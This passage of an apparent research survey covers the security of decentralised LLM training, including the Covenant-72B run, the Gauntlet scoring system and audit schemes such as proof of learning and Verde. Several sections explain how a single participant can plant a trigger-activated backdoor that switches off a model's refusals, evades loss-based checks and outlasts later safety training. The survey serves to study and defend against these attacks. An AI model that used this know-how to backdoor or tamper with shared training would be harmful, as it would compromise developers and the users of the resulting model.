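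At a rate of 30%, the results are much harder to interpret. In seven of twelve tests, the sabotaged model had a lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted, learning their training examples too closely to do well on new text. That is plausible, but it would make the clean models a poor baseline for measuring small amounts of damage.

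Lu and colleagues' proposed defence gives each participant a copy of the preceding stage's layers as well as its own, so it can repeat its neighbour's calculation and raise an alarm if the results differ. An extra connection that skips one stage lets the participant check that its neighbour used the input it received. They argue that this detects tampering with certainty, based on a logical proof rather than measurements, and they assume that only one stage is malicious.

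An alarm does not identify the culprit, because a malicious participant can also raise a false one. Routing all messages through a trusted server narrows the suspects to two neighbouring stages, and training skips both for that step. Under attack, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on scientific abstracts reached a perplexity of 28 with this defence and 818 without a defence. The clean model did worse than the defended one, at 59, so here too the clean run may have overfitted.

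### A backdoor planted from one stage

Watching the loss does little to protect against a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first backdoor planted through a pipeline. Ersoy and Blagoev work at Gensyn, which develops decentralised training.

The experiment used Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model with about one billion parameters that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Its 16 layers were divided into four equal stages, and the attacker controlled the second. The shared task was supervised fine-tuning on conversations about finance. The attacker knew the original model and which layers it would hold, but it could not read the prompts or the model's answers, supply training examples, or change the other three stages.

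Before the shared training began, the attacker trained a private copy of the model, changing only the layers in its own stage. The copy learned to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present and to refuse them otherwise. During the shared training, the attacker made the same change to its stage of the shared model. The other participants did their work honestly.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests kept out of training, and a separate safety model judged the answers. Without the trigger, 80% of the answers were safe. With it, 6% were, an attack success rate of 94%. A model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no attacker also gave unsafe answers to about 20% of the requests, because fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can weaken a model's refusals. The attack therefore added about 74 percentage points to the share of unsafe answers. It hardly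 affected the loss on held-out financial conversations, so the run would have looked successful to the organiser.

Controlling one stage is enough because all of the model's processing passes through it. The attacker never sees the words of a prompt, but the activations that reach its stage carry information about them, including whether the trigger is present. The attacker can train the stage to pass on different activations when it is, and the later stages, run by honest participants, process whatever they receive. The clean model's unsafe answers suggest that it could already produce harmful content, so the attacker probably had to teach it little about harmful subjects and mainly had to switch off the refusals. The honest participants' training didn't correct the fault because their financial conversations didn't contain the trigger, so training on them didn't push the model to unlearn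 its response to it.

Ersoy and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the finished model to refuse again, using good answers from the same collection of harmful requests that the attacker had drawn on. The backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests with the trigger. Safety training did erase the backdoor from a cruder version of the attack, in which the attacker made its whole change at once at the start. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of the study, adds that this version had caused a large jump in the loss. Safety training can therefore remove some backdoors, but an organiser who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether it has worked.

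### How far the result reaches

The attacker in this experiment was one of four participants and held every copy of the second stage, which contained a quarter of the model's layers. In a larger pipeline, one participant would normally hold a smaller share of the model. In the Macrocosmos run, each stage was about a sixteenth of the model. In the Pluralis run, an average of 47 contributor machines served each stage over the 40 days, though not all at once, so averaging would have diluted a change that only one of them made. Ersoy and colleagues did not test how small a piece of the model an attacker needs to control, or what happens when honest participants hold copies of the same piece.

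The model was also very small, with a billion parameters. Larger models have more layers and may have had more extensive safety training, which could make the attack harder. But they may also be better at learning a rule that applies only when a particular word is present, which could make it easier. One experiment on a model this size can't show which effect is stronger.

The attacker must know the original model, which is often easy because participants in shared fine-tuning need the parameters of at least their own stage, and organisers usually start from a model that anyone can download. Ersoy and colleagues argue that an attacker who didn't know its position could prepare for every possible one with extra work. The method also needs a finished model to start from. An attacker could not prepare its change in the same way for pre-training, because the parameters begin as random numbers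 and change enormously. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning.

The only defence the study tested was the later safety training. Gensyn nevertheless concludes that "learning based verification systems", which judge participants by whether the model keeps learning, "may not provide any security". The evidence supports this conclusion for an organiser who monitors only the loss on the fine-tuning task.

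Duplicated layers of the kind Lu and colleagues propose might catch this attack if the neighbour updates its own copy according to the agreed rules, because that copy and the attacker's altered layers will soon give different results. If the neighbour instead takes its copy from the attacker, both will contain the backdoor and give the same results.

### Checking the traffic between stages

Duplicating every calculation halves the speed of training. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,483 tokens per second with duplication to 12,966 without it. The first figure is exactly half the second, so it appears to have been calculated rather than measured. The researchers, who also work at Pluralis, designed a check that repeats no work and takes less computation.

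All traffic between stages goes through trusted machines called verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that the copies of a stage have sent, and measures how far each new message is from that average. It sets the permitted distance based on how much earlier honest messages varied. A participant is removed after exceeding the limit five times, or banned immediately for an extreme deviation. When a verifier flags a message, it alerts the verifiers downstream so that they don't penalize honest participants for numbers corrupted upstream.

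This requires a good deal of trust. The organiser controls the verifiers, honest participants hold the first and last layers, and only honest participants take part in an opening period while the averages settle. Fewer than half of the copies of each stage may be malicious. That last condition is stricter than an honest majority overall, because attackers could happen to cluster in one stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if p stages have d copies each and the organiser assigns participants at random, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious participants is no more than

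dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

With 16 stages and 100 copies of each, the formula allows 528 malicious participants out of 1,600, or 33%, at 95% confidence. With eight copies of each stage, as in most of the paper's experiments, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that confidence, even against one attacker. The experiments avoid this problem by fixing the malicious share of each stage in advance.

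In the main tests, 128 workers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. The verifiers caught every attacker in most of the attacks on activations. One attack raised the loss from 3.82 to 11.76 without the defence, but the loss was 3.81 with it. The verifiers caught no attackers in two types of attack on gradients, one of which was tried at three strengths, but these attacks raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99.

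Harder tests mixed several attacks and made 37.5% of the workers at each stage malicious. The table shows results from some of these tests. Precision is the percentage of banned workers that were malicious, recall is the percentage of malicious workers that the verifiers caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss with attack and defence | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
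| Llama-3 design, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-4 design, 0.4 billion | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 1 billion | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3 design, 4 billion | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

In the largest run, with 176 workers, nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection. Some individual attacks escaped more often, and one went entirely undetected in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little damage, and they prove that such tampering can move the final model only by an amount proportional to the permitted distance. This is a good answer to sabotage, but it doesn't help much against a backdoor, since Ersoy and colleagues' attack also left the loss almost unchanged. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that backdoors are outside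 the scope of their method.

The system Macrocosmos uses has a similar gap. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), it sends data along different routes through the pipeline and estimates how much each participant contributes to the model's improvement. This score can expose participants who do no useful work, but a participant who trains its layers properly and also adds a backdoor may score well.

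### When every participant holds the whole model

In federated fine-tuning, each participant trains a complete copy of the model, so a server can test each copy before merging it with the others. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied two such tests in *Ghost in the Cloud*. One rejects updates that make the model worse at its task. The other sends harmful requests to the updated model and rejects the update if the model complies. Together, the tests stopped simple attempts to remove a model's refusals. With a refined attack that used a trigger, a single participant reached an 80% success rate across three chat models, and the tests detected the attack only 7% of the time.

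This result is worse for organisers than the pipeline result in one respect, because the server had access to whole models and examined their behaviour. The attack success rate is lower than the 94% in the pipeline experiment, but the rates come from different models and tests, so they don't show which arrangement is safer.

An earlier study, *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), found that participants could weaken a shared model's safety by training on harmful answers, and that the server had difficulty telling their models from those of honest participants. To repair this general loss of safety, the server generated safe examples and fine-tuned the merged model on them before release. Ersoy and colleagues' result suggests that this remedy may be less reliable against a backdoor, although they tested it on a pipeline.

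Other defences try to recognise malicious updates and filter them out, as *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) does with a classifier. The paper tested this method with 30% of participants malicious, on two models of seven and eight billion parameters, both considerably larger than the one in the pipeline experiment. The method produced safer merged models than the alternatives did and added 3.2% to training time.

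*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results, from a network of 16 participants with no server. Each participant fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and averaged it with those of its neighbours. One participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. Honest participants absorbed the backdoor and passed it on. After the final round, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours averaged between 48% and 63%, depending on the model and data, and it reached 78% for the worst-affected participant in one setting. For the first twelve rounds, the rate stayed close to that of a run with no attacker, so an early test would have missed the backdoor.

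Their defence, CHORUS, has each participant test the adapters it receives by prompting them. A model with a refusal backdoor copies an example of a refusal more readily than a clean model does, even if the example contains the wrong trigger. Everyone who received the same adapter shares results, and a majority vote can reject it. A second test checks for refusal phrases that the adapter seems to have memorised. With both tests, the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, and no honest participant's rate exceeded 10%. CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter and at most 4.7% of honest ones.

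The tests need a complete model that can answer a prompt, so they can't be run on a single stage of a pipeline. They also need an honest majority among each participant's neighbours. Because they check for unusual refusals, they don't show that CHORUS would detect the opposite kind of backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model comply with requests it should refuse.

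## Covenant-72B: a large model pre-trained by anyone who wished to join

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers pre-trained together over the internet. Anyone with the necessary hardware could join without approval, and the project paid contributors in cryptocurrency. Each contributor held a complete copy of the model, rather than one part of it as in a pipeline, so the organisers could test and average whole updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Covenant-72B* as the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet at the time.

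### The run and the model

Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, launched it on 12 September 2025, according to its progress report *Checkpoint-One*. The training data was about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text from the public DCLM collection. In each round, a contributor trained its copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and uploaded an update that summed up those steps. It sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 parameters, at two bits each, and carried the smaller changes over to later rounds. This compression cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round over ordinary internet connections.

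The project calls each registered account a peer. A mean of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and a mean of 16.9 of those updates were averaged together, with a limit of 20. At least 70 accounts contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because accounts can change owners. But one person can also own several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent people.

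A peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors to compete. Cruz, whose company runs a rival project, objects that "almost no one can join" when the hardware costs $50 an hour.

The finished base model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B and K2, two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. LLaMA-2-70B is a 2023 Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and K2 is an open model trained on 1.4 trillion.

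| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 80.4% | 76.4% |

In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

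Covenant-72B leads on MMLU because of the last stage of pre-training. Before that stage, it scored 62.5%, below both other models. The organisers then switched to a curated mix of instructions, code, mathematics and web text, which made up only 1.3% of all the tokens but raised the score by 4.6 percentage points.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

A system called Gauntlet decided which updates to use. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it with an earlier open run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

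The validator, the party that scores updates, tries a peer's update on a copy of the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting text. It calculates

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ stands for the model's current parameters, Δ for the peer's update, D for a random sample of the training data, and L for the average loss on that sample. A positive score means that the update helped. The step size β is smaller than the one in the real training, because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of many. At full size, even an honest update could raise the loss.

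Peers can see each other's uploads, so a lazy peer could copy someone else's update instead of doing the work. One person could also register twice and upload the same update from both accounts. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training data in every round. Training on a text usually improves the model's predictions of that text more than its predictions of other text. The validator therefore calculates the loss score on the assigned data as well as on random data, and keeps a running average of which one is higher:

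μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned data − score on random data).

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ determines how slowly the average changes. If a peer trains on its assigned data, μ tends to stay above zero. If it copies another peer's update, that update has no particular connection to the data it was assigned, so the +1s and −1s roughly cancel and μ stays near zero.

Loss scores vary widely from round to round, even for a peer that always works in the same way. The order of the peers within a round is more consistent, so the validator ranks the peers it has scored and uses the ranking to update each peer's long-term rating. The rating method, OpenSkill, comes from multiplayer games, where most players never meet each other. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice as much data as another soon had a clearly higher rating, and the rating of a peer whose model was three rounds out of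 date fell quickly.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of peers. Each update must arrive on time and in the right format. Peers also send a few of their model's parameters so the validator can tell whether their copies are up to date. Each time a peer fails a check, the validator multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75.

A peer's overall score is μ times its rating. Only the peers with the highest scores contribute to the average, and they contribute equally.

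Gauntlet scales the updates to a common size before averaging them, so that no peer can dominate by sending very large values. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it divided each update by its own length and, after averaging, kept only the direction of each change, so every parameter moved up or down by the same amount. For Covenant-72B, the organisers scaled updates relative to the median length. The scaling relies on honest updates having similar lengths, which is reasonable to expect when all peers train on random portions of the same data.

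### One peer's weight in the earlier run

The earlier run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator calculated loss scores for five peers, and the updates of the 15 peers with the highest overall scores went into the average.

Suppose the validator picks a certain peer as one of the five. The peer's update lowers the loss on random data from 2.500 to 2.496, a loss score of 0.004. On the peer's assigned data, the loss falls from 2.510 to 2.504, a score of 0.006. The assigned data score is higher, so the sign is +1. If μ was 0.60 and γ is 0.9, the new μ is

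0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

The peer comes second among the five, and its rating rises from 24 to 25. Its overall score is therefore 0.64 × 25 = 16. If that puts it among the top 15, its update gets a weight of 1/15, or 6.7%, whether it is first or fifteenth.

Now suppose the peer's next upload arrives late. Its μ falls to 0.48 and its overall score to 12. If the fifteenth-best peer scores 13, the late peer's weight drops to zero and another peer takes its place.

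The validator computed only five loss scores per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in every average had not been loss-tested in that round. The peers who sent them were included mainly because of their past performance. If 25 peers took part, the validator would score each one every five rounds on average, and a peer would have about a one-in-nine chance of going without a loss score for any given ten rounds.

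### Rewards and fake identities

Gauntlet's payments discourage people from posing as multiple peers. Each peer's share of the reward is proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score on the network. Suppose this gap grew in proportion to computing power. Someone who used ten processors for a single peer would have a gap of 10 and earn 100 units. If they instead ran ten peers with one processor each, each peer would have a gap of 1 and the ten would earn 10 units in total.

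However, the scores depend on rankings, so they need not grow in proportion to computing power. If a peer with half the hardware achieved 80% of a full-sized peer's gap, two such peers would together earn 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 times as much as the full-sized peer, so splitting would be profitable. Lidin and colleagues show in simulations that more data leads to a higher rating, but they do not measure how much higher the rating must be to make splitting unprofitable.

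The assigned data give stronger protection, because an operator can't easily reuse one account's calculations for another. Peers that process more data also tend to score higher, so each additional account needs substantial hardware of its own. At about 21 minutes each, Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds come to roughly 2,200 hours. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour, running one competitive peer throughout would have cost about $110,000.

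But an attacker who wants to change the model cares more about influence than payment, and every chosen peer's contribution counts equally, regardless of its computing power. Three chosen peers would have made up about 18% of the contributors in an average round. Their hardware would have cost about $330,000 for the whole run, and the attacker would have recovered part of that through the rewards. A company or a government could afford this, though it would be expensive for a vandal.

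### What the loss score misses

Gauntlet works well against updates that are useless or destructive. An update that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text gets a negative loss score, and the peer that sent it soon loses its place. Scaling limits the damage the peer can do before then. In the earlier run, Lidin and colleagues observed that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious peers. It did not slow training in simulations with only honest peers.

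A backdoor is much harder to catch this way, because the validator measures the average loss on ordinary text, which rarely contains the trigger. A peer that trains properly on its assigned data and also trains in a backdoor could still get good scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, listing undetected malicious peers among the system's remaining risks.

Gauntlet is also designed to give peers a lot of freedom. It pays for results, so a peer may change its settings or train on more data than the organisers assigned. In the first half of the earlier run, the model learned faster than a comparison model trained in the standard way. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that peers were processing extra data or improving their methods. They could not measure how much data each peer used, and Covenant AI also had to estimate the number of tokens in the larger run. Without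 knowing how much text a peer has trained on, the organisers can't tell whether some of it was poisoned.

Scaling the updates does not solve this problem. In an average round of the larger run, one malicious peer would have had a weight of about 6%, and small pushes in the same direction can add up over thousands of rounds. Taking the median of the updates would limit the peer more strictly, but it doesn't work with such heavy compression. Each peer sends a value for only one parameter in 64 and leaves the others at zero. Unless more than half of the peers sent a value for the same parameter, its median would be zero, so the model would hardly learn anything.

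The validator could instead look for bad behaviour directly. It already applies individual updates to a copy of the model, so it could prompt that copy and examine the answers. Biswas and colleagues do something similar with the adapters in their fine-tuning network. They point out that most methods for screening other participants' updates come from work on classifiers, while most backdoor detectors for language models examine one finished model in isolation. Prompting would probably be less effective in pre-training, because a single round changes the model only slightly and a base model doesn't reliably answer questions.

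Neither of the two Gauntlet runs included an experiment in planting a backdoor, so the malicious share an attacker would need is unknown.

### What stayed under central control

Anyone could join, but the organisers chose the training data, converted it to tokens and stored it for peers to download. An outsider couldn't add a poisoned document to this shared collection, though a peer could train on other text on its own machines.

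The validator also had considerable power. Gauntlet is designed to combine scores from several validators, each of which must deposit tokens that it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the version that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest deposit supplied both the list of chosen peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. A malicious validator in that position could have favoured its own accounts or handed out an altered model. Problems also arose without malice. The validator for the larger run was sometimes unstable, for instance because it ran out of memory, and this could leave peers out of sync with the shared model.

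All updates passed through Cloudflare, a commercial cloud service, which made the project dependent on one company but also left a record of who had uploaded what and when. If someone later found a backdoor, investigators could trace it using the stored updates, provided the peers had kept their files.

Covenant AI did the final fine-tuning offline, training the model on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics, science and agent tasks to produce a chat model. Outsiders therefore could not tamper with the updates at this stage. But later training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor, as the pipeline experiment showed.

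Organisers may do less of this work in later projects. Covenant AI was also developing Grail, a platform where outsiders would generate completions for reinforcement learning.

### No published audit for backdoors

Lidin and colleagues tested the chat model on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They report no test for backdoors, and outside researchers do not appear to have published one either. This leaves open whether anyone compromised the model.

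Good benchmark results can't rule out a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, found that benchmarks missed an implanted behaviour because they average over ordinary use. It recommends tests that vary the context, the available tools and the randomness of the model's answers, and that probe further wherever the behaviour begins to change. How to build such a test is still an open question. The study covered only one trigger and one harmful behaviour, in two sizes of the same model.

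Covenant AI released the model's parameters, including copies from various points in training, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them. But *SilentCall*'s method for inspecting parameters requires a clean model made with the same recipe for comparison. Nobody has one for Covenant-72B, and training one on similar hardware would cost nearly $2 million at $50 an hour per peer.

### A different check in IOTA

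Macrocosmos, Cruz's company, designed its pipeline system to check the work itself. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a validator chooses a participant at random, repeats part of its training and compares the results. Participants don't know when a validator is checking them. Their pay depends on how many batches they process, so they gain nothing by inventing a better training method.

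This approach could catch a malicious change that doesn't affect the loss, as long as it makes the participant's results differ enough from the validator's. Gauntlet can't use the same check because it lets peers choose their own methods, which encourages them to improve the training. This freedom also makes poisoning harder to recognise, because there is no single correct result to compare an update with.

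Macrocosmos omitted from the first release its other scoring method, which is based on the routes that data take through the pipeline. It had tested this method only in a simple simulation with 25 participants. The simulation assumed that a malicious participant would raise the loss by 10%, so it provides no evidence about backdoors that leave the loss unchanged.

### What happened after the run

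On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted the run and paid the peers. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised network and, among other accusations, of suspending token payments to the project. Steeves, who also co-authored the Gauntlet paper, replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. OpenAgents, a rival network, claims in *OAPN #3* that some people connected with Covenant AI's training platform have since moved to it.

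The Covenant team had already found a weakness in its reward system. Token prices and hardware costs left peers in the 72-billion-parameter run little room to optimise, and their performance stopped improving, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*. The team planned to turn more parts of the training into competitions.

Bittensor went much further in this direction. Four days after Covenant AI left, the same part of the network relaunched with a contest called Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. Competitors download the current best model, train it however they like and submit a complete new model, so no updates are averaged. If the new model has a lower loss, it replaces the old one, and everyone else starts from it.

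*Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' public information page for the model, describes the contest's first major product. From 2 June to 10 August 2026, the competition compared 2,163 challengers with the best model at the time, and 203 of the challengers won. To win, a challenger had to lower the loss by more than 0.0015, with a statistical test to rule out luck. The best model has only 8.6 billion parameters but scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B.

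Teutonic is considerably more exposed to poisoning than Gauntlet. A malicious peer in Covenant-72B would have supplied about a seventeenth of an average round's update, whereas each winner in Teutonic supplied every parameter of the shared model. One malicious winner would therefore be enough to introduce a backdoor. Later competitors would inherit it and have no particular reason to remove it, because the contest rewards only a lower loss. The information page does not identify the training data or document any safety training.

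## Random audits of outsourced training steps

An organiser can audit a contributor's work by repeating part of it and comparing the results, as in Macrocosmos's pipeline system, rather than scoring updates by their effect on the loss. If the organiser supplies the starting parameters, the training examples, their order and all the settings, an honest contributor has almost no choices to make, and anyone who repeats the work should get nearly the same numbers. Unlike robust averaging, an audit doesn't need an honest majority of contributors, because the auditor compares each result with its own.

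Recomputing every step would double the cost of training, so auditors check a sample. Suppose an auditor recomputes a random 10% of steps and recognises every false one. A contributor who falsifies one step escapes detection 90% of the time, but that chance falls to 35% for ten false steps and 0.5% for fifty. Sparse audits therefore usually catch attacks that require many false steps but often miss those that require only a few.

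The contributor must commit to its results before it learns which steps the auditor will check, so that it can't change those steps undetected. It usually commits by publishing a hash of the results file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes.

### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early scheme in which the trainer regularly saves checkpoints of the model's parameters and records which examples it used at each step. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the trainer's. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data. In one of the paper's experiments, a pass took 390 steps, so checking a single stretch of 39 steps per pass would take a tenth as much computation as the training.

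The stretches have to be short because small numerical differences build up. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of an image classifier with the same data, order and starting parameters. When they repeated one step at a time, the result differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run, the difference was about 96% of that distance, so even an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

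Proof-of-learning was meant to prove that someone had done the work of training, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon reported forgeries that took less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) could not reproduce some of these and found that stricter settings stopped others, but it also presented new forgeries that worked across settings and took even less work. The verifier has to tolerate some numerical noise, which can let false steps pass, and a predictable rule for choosing what to check helps the forger. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can make the scheme provably robust without a better theory of how neural networks train.

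Choosing steps at random makes audits unpredictable, but checking suspicious steps first can catch some deviations sooner. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this guided approach on the fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the loss and the size of updates to identify suspicious steps. Guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than unguided ones to catch two changes to the learning rate. They took 38% more time to catch skipped updates, which did not look suspicious by those measures.

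### Settling a dispute between two trainers

Gensyn's Verde system gives the same job to at least two trainers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the referee's method from earlier work on ordinary computer programs.

Suppose two trainers disagree after 10,000 steps. Each sends the referee a hash of its model at every hundredth step. The hashes agree at step 3,700 and differ at step 3,800, so the trainers repeat those hundred steps and send a hash for each. These hashes first differ at step 3,742. The referee compares the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one where the trainers had the same inputs but different outputs. It then computes that operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the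 computing resources needed to run the model.

The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest and agree with each other, no dispute arises and the client accepts a false result. Hiring two trainers doubles the cost of the job, but a cryptographic proof, which would let a single trainer show mathematically that it had followed the instructions, costs far more. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. Proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million parameters.

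### Why honest machines disagree

Verde depends on honest trainers getting identical results, but they usually don't when their hardware differs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

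Different models of graphics processor split a calculation among thousands of parallel threads in different ways, so they add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results because of rounding. These differences grow over many steps, and even the smallest changes the hash completely.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every machine add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and one processor per trainer, but developers usually train large models on many processors at lower precision.

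Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, instead have the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round them off. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another machine might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor does the same rounding. They got exactly matching results on three types of Nvidia processor, for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. According to Arun and colleagues, this method adds 20% to 40% to the training time for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Many cryptographic proof systems avoid rounding differences by using whole numbers, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), but this changes the calculation itself.

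An auditor can also measure how much the results from honest machines differ and accept any result within that range. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this on ten types of processor, comparing gradients instead of parameters. *TAO* (2025) uses a similar tolerance to settle disputes about the output of finished models. With a fixed configuration, the OVIG check rejected less than 0.5% of honest work, and auditing added 14.3% to the computation. The check caught every instance of four kinds of faulty training. An attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, although the same approach beat each of three older checks in at least one setting. This evidence is better than any for proof of learning, but it is experimental and doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

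### When penalties deter

Su and colleagues also require a deposit, which the trainer forfeits if it fails an audit. Cheating doesn't pay if the forfeited amount L satisfies

L > (C + (1 − p)V) / (p − η) − R,

where C is the cost the trainer saves by cheating, V the private value of a successful attack, p the chance that the audit catches it, η the chance of rejecting an honest trainer, and R the payment for the job.

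Suppose a training job pays $10,000, and an audit has a 10% chance of catching a cheat and a 0.5% chance of rejecting an honest trainer. A deposit of about $530 would deter a lazy trainer who could save $1,000 by cheating. Deterring an attacker who saves nothing but values a backdoor at $1 million would require a deposit of about $9.5 million, which few honest contributors could afford. Financial penalties are therefore much better at preventing laziness than sabotage.

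### A race between planting and fading

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) combines audits with a second protection, the tendency of later honest training to wear a backdoor away. In its model, an owner hands out training one step at a time, each to a trainer picked at random from n trainers, of whom f are malicious. Each step therefore goes to a malicious trainer with probability p = f/n and to an honest one with probability q = 1 − p. A backdoor takes hold after τ malicious steps. It survives π honest steps in a row, and one more removes it.

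They describe this as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. In a small example with τ = 2, π = 1 and half the trainers malicious, the backdoor can be absent, half-planted, present or fading. Two malicious steps in a row take it from absent to present. One honest step then makes it fade, and a malicious step while it is fading returns it to full strength. A second honest step in a row removes the backdoor, but only takes the model back to half-planted, so a single malicious step restores it.

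Once present, the backdoor in this example lasts six steps on average before two honest steps in a row remove it. If honest steps leave a half-planted backdoor as it is, the backdoor returns after two steps on average, so it is present 6/(6 + 2) = 75% of the time. If an honest step instead erases a half-planted backdoor, the backdoor returns after four steps on average and is present 6/(6 + 4) = 60% of the time.

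In general, the long-run share of time with a working backdoor is

T / (T + W), where T = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1)).

T is the average time the backdoor lasts, and W is the average time until it returns. W is 1/p if partial progress survives honest steps and 1/p^τ if one honest step erases it. Seddik and colleagues used these formulas to calculate the following percentages.

| Malicious share of trainers | τ | π | Backdoor present, if partial progress survives | Backdoor present, if an honest step erases it |
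|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 98.4% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 68.6% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 46.9% | 0.0% |

If half the trainers are malicious, honest training alone can fail almost completely. When π is 10, removing the backdoor takes 11 honest steps in a row, and the chance that any particular 11 steps are all honest is one in 2,048. If a tenth of the trainers are malicious, the chance of failure could be 68.6% or 0.02%, depending on what honest steps do to a partly planted backdoor. The true figure is presumably between the two, but a range that wide does little to help an owner decide whether audits are necessary.

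### Adding audits and penalties

In this scheme, the owner audits a random 10% of steps, and each audit catches a malicious update 90% of the time. When it does, the owner discards the update and cuts the trainer's weight by 20%. A trainer's weight determines how often it gets a turn.

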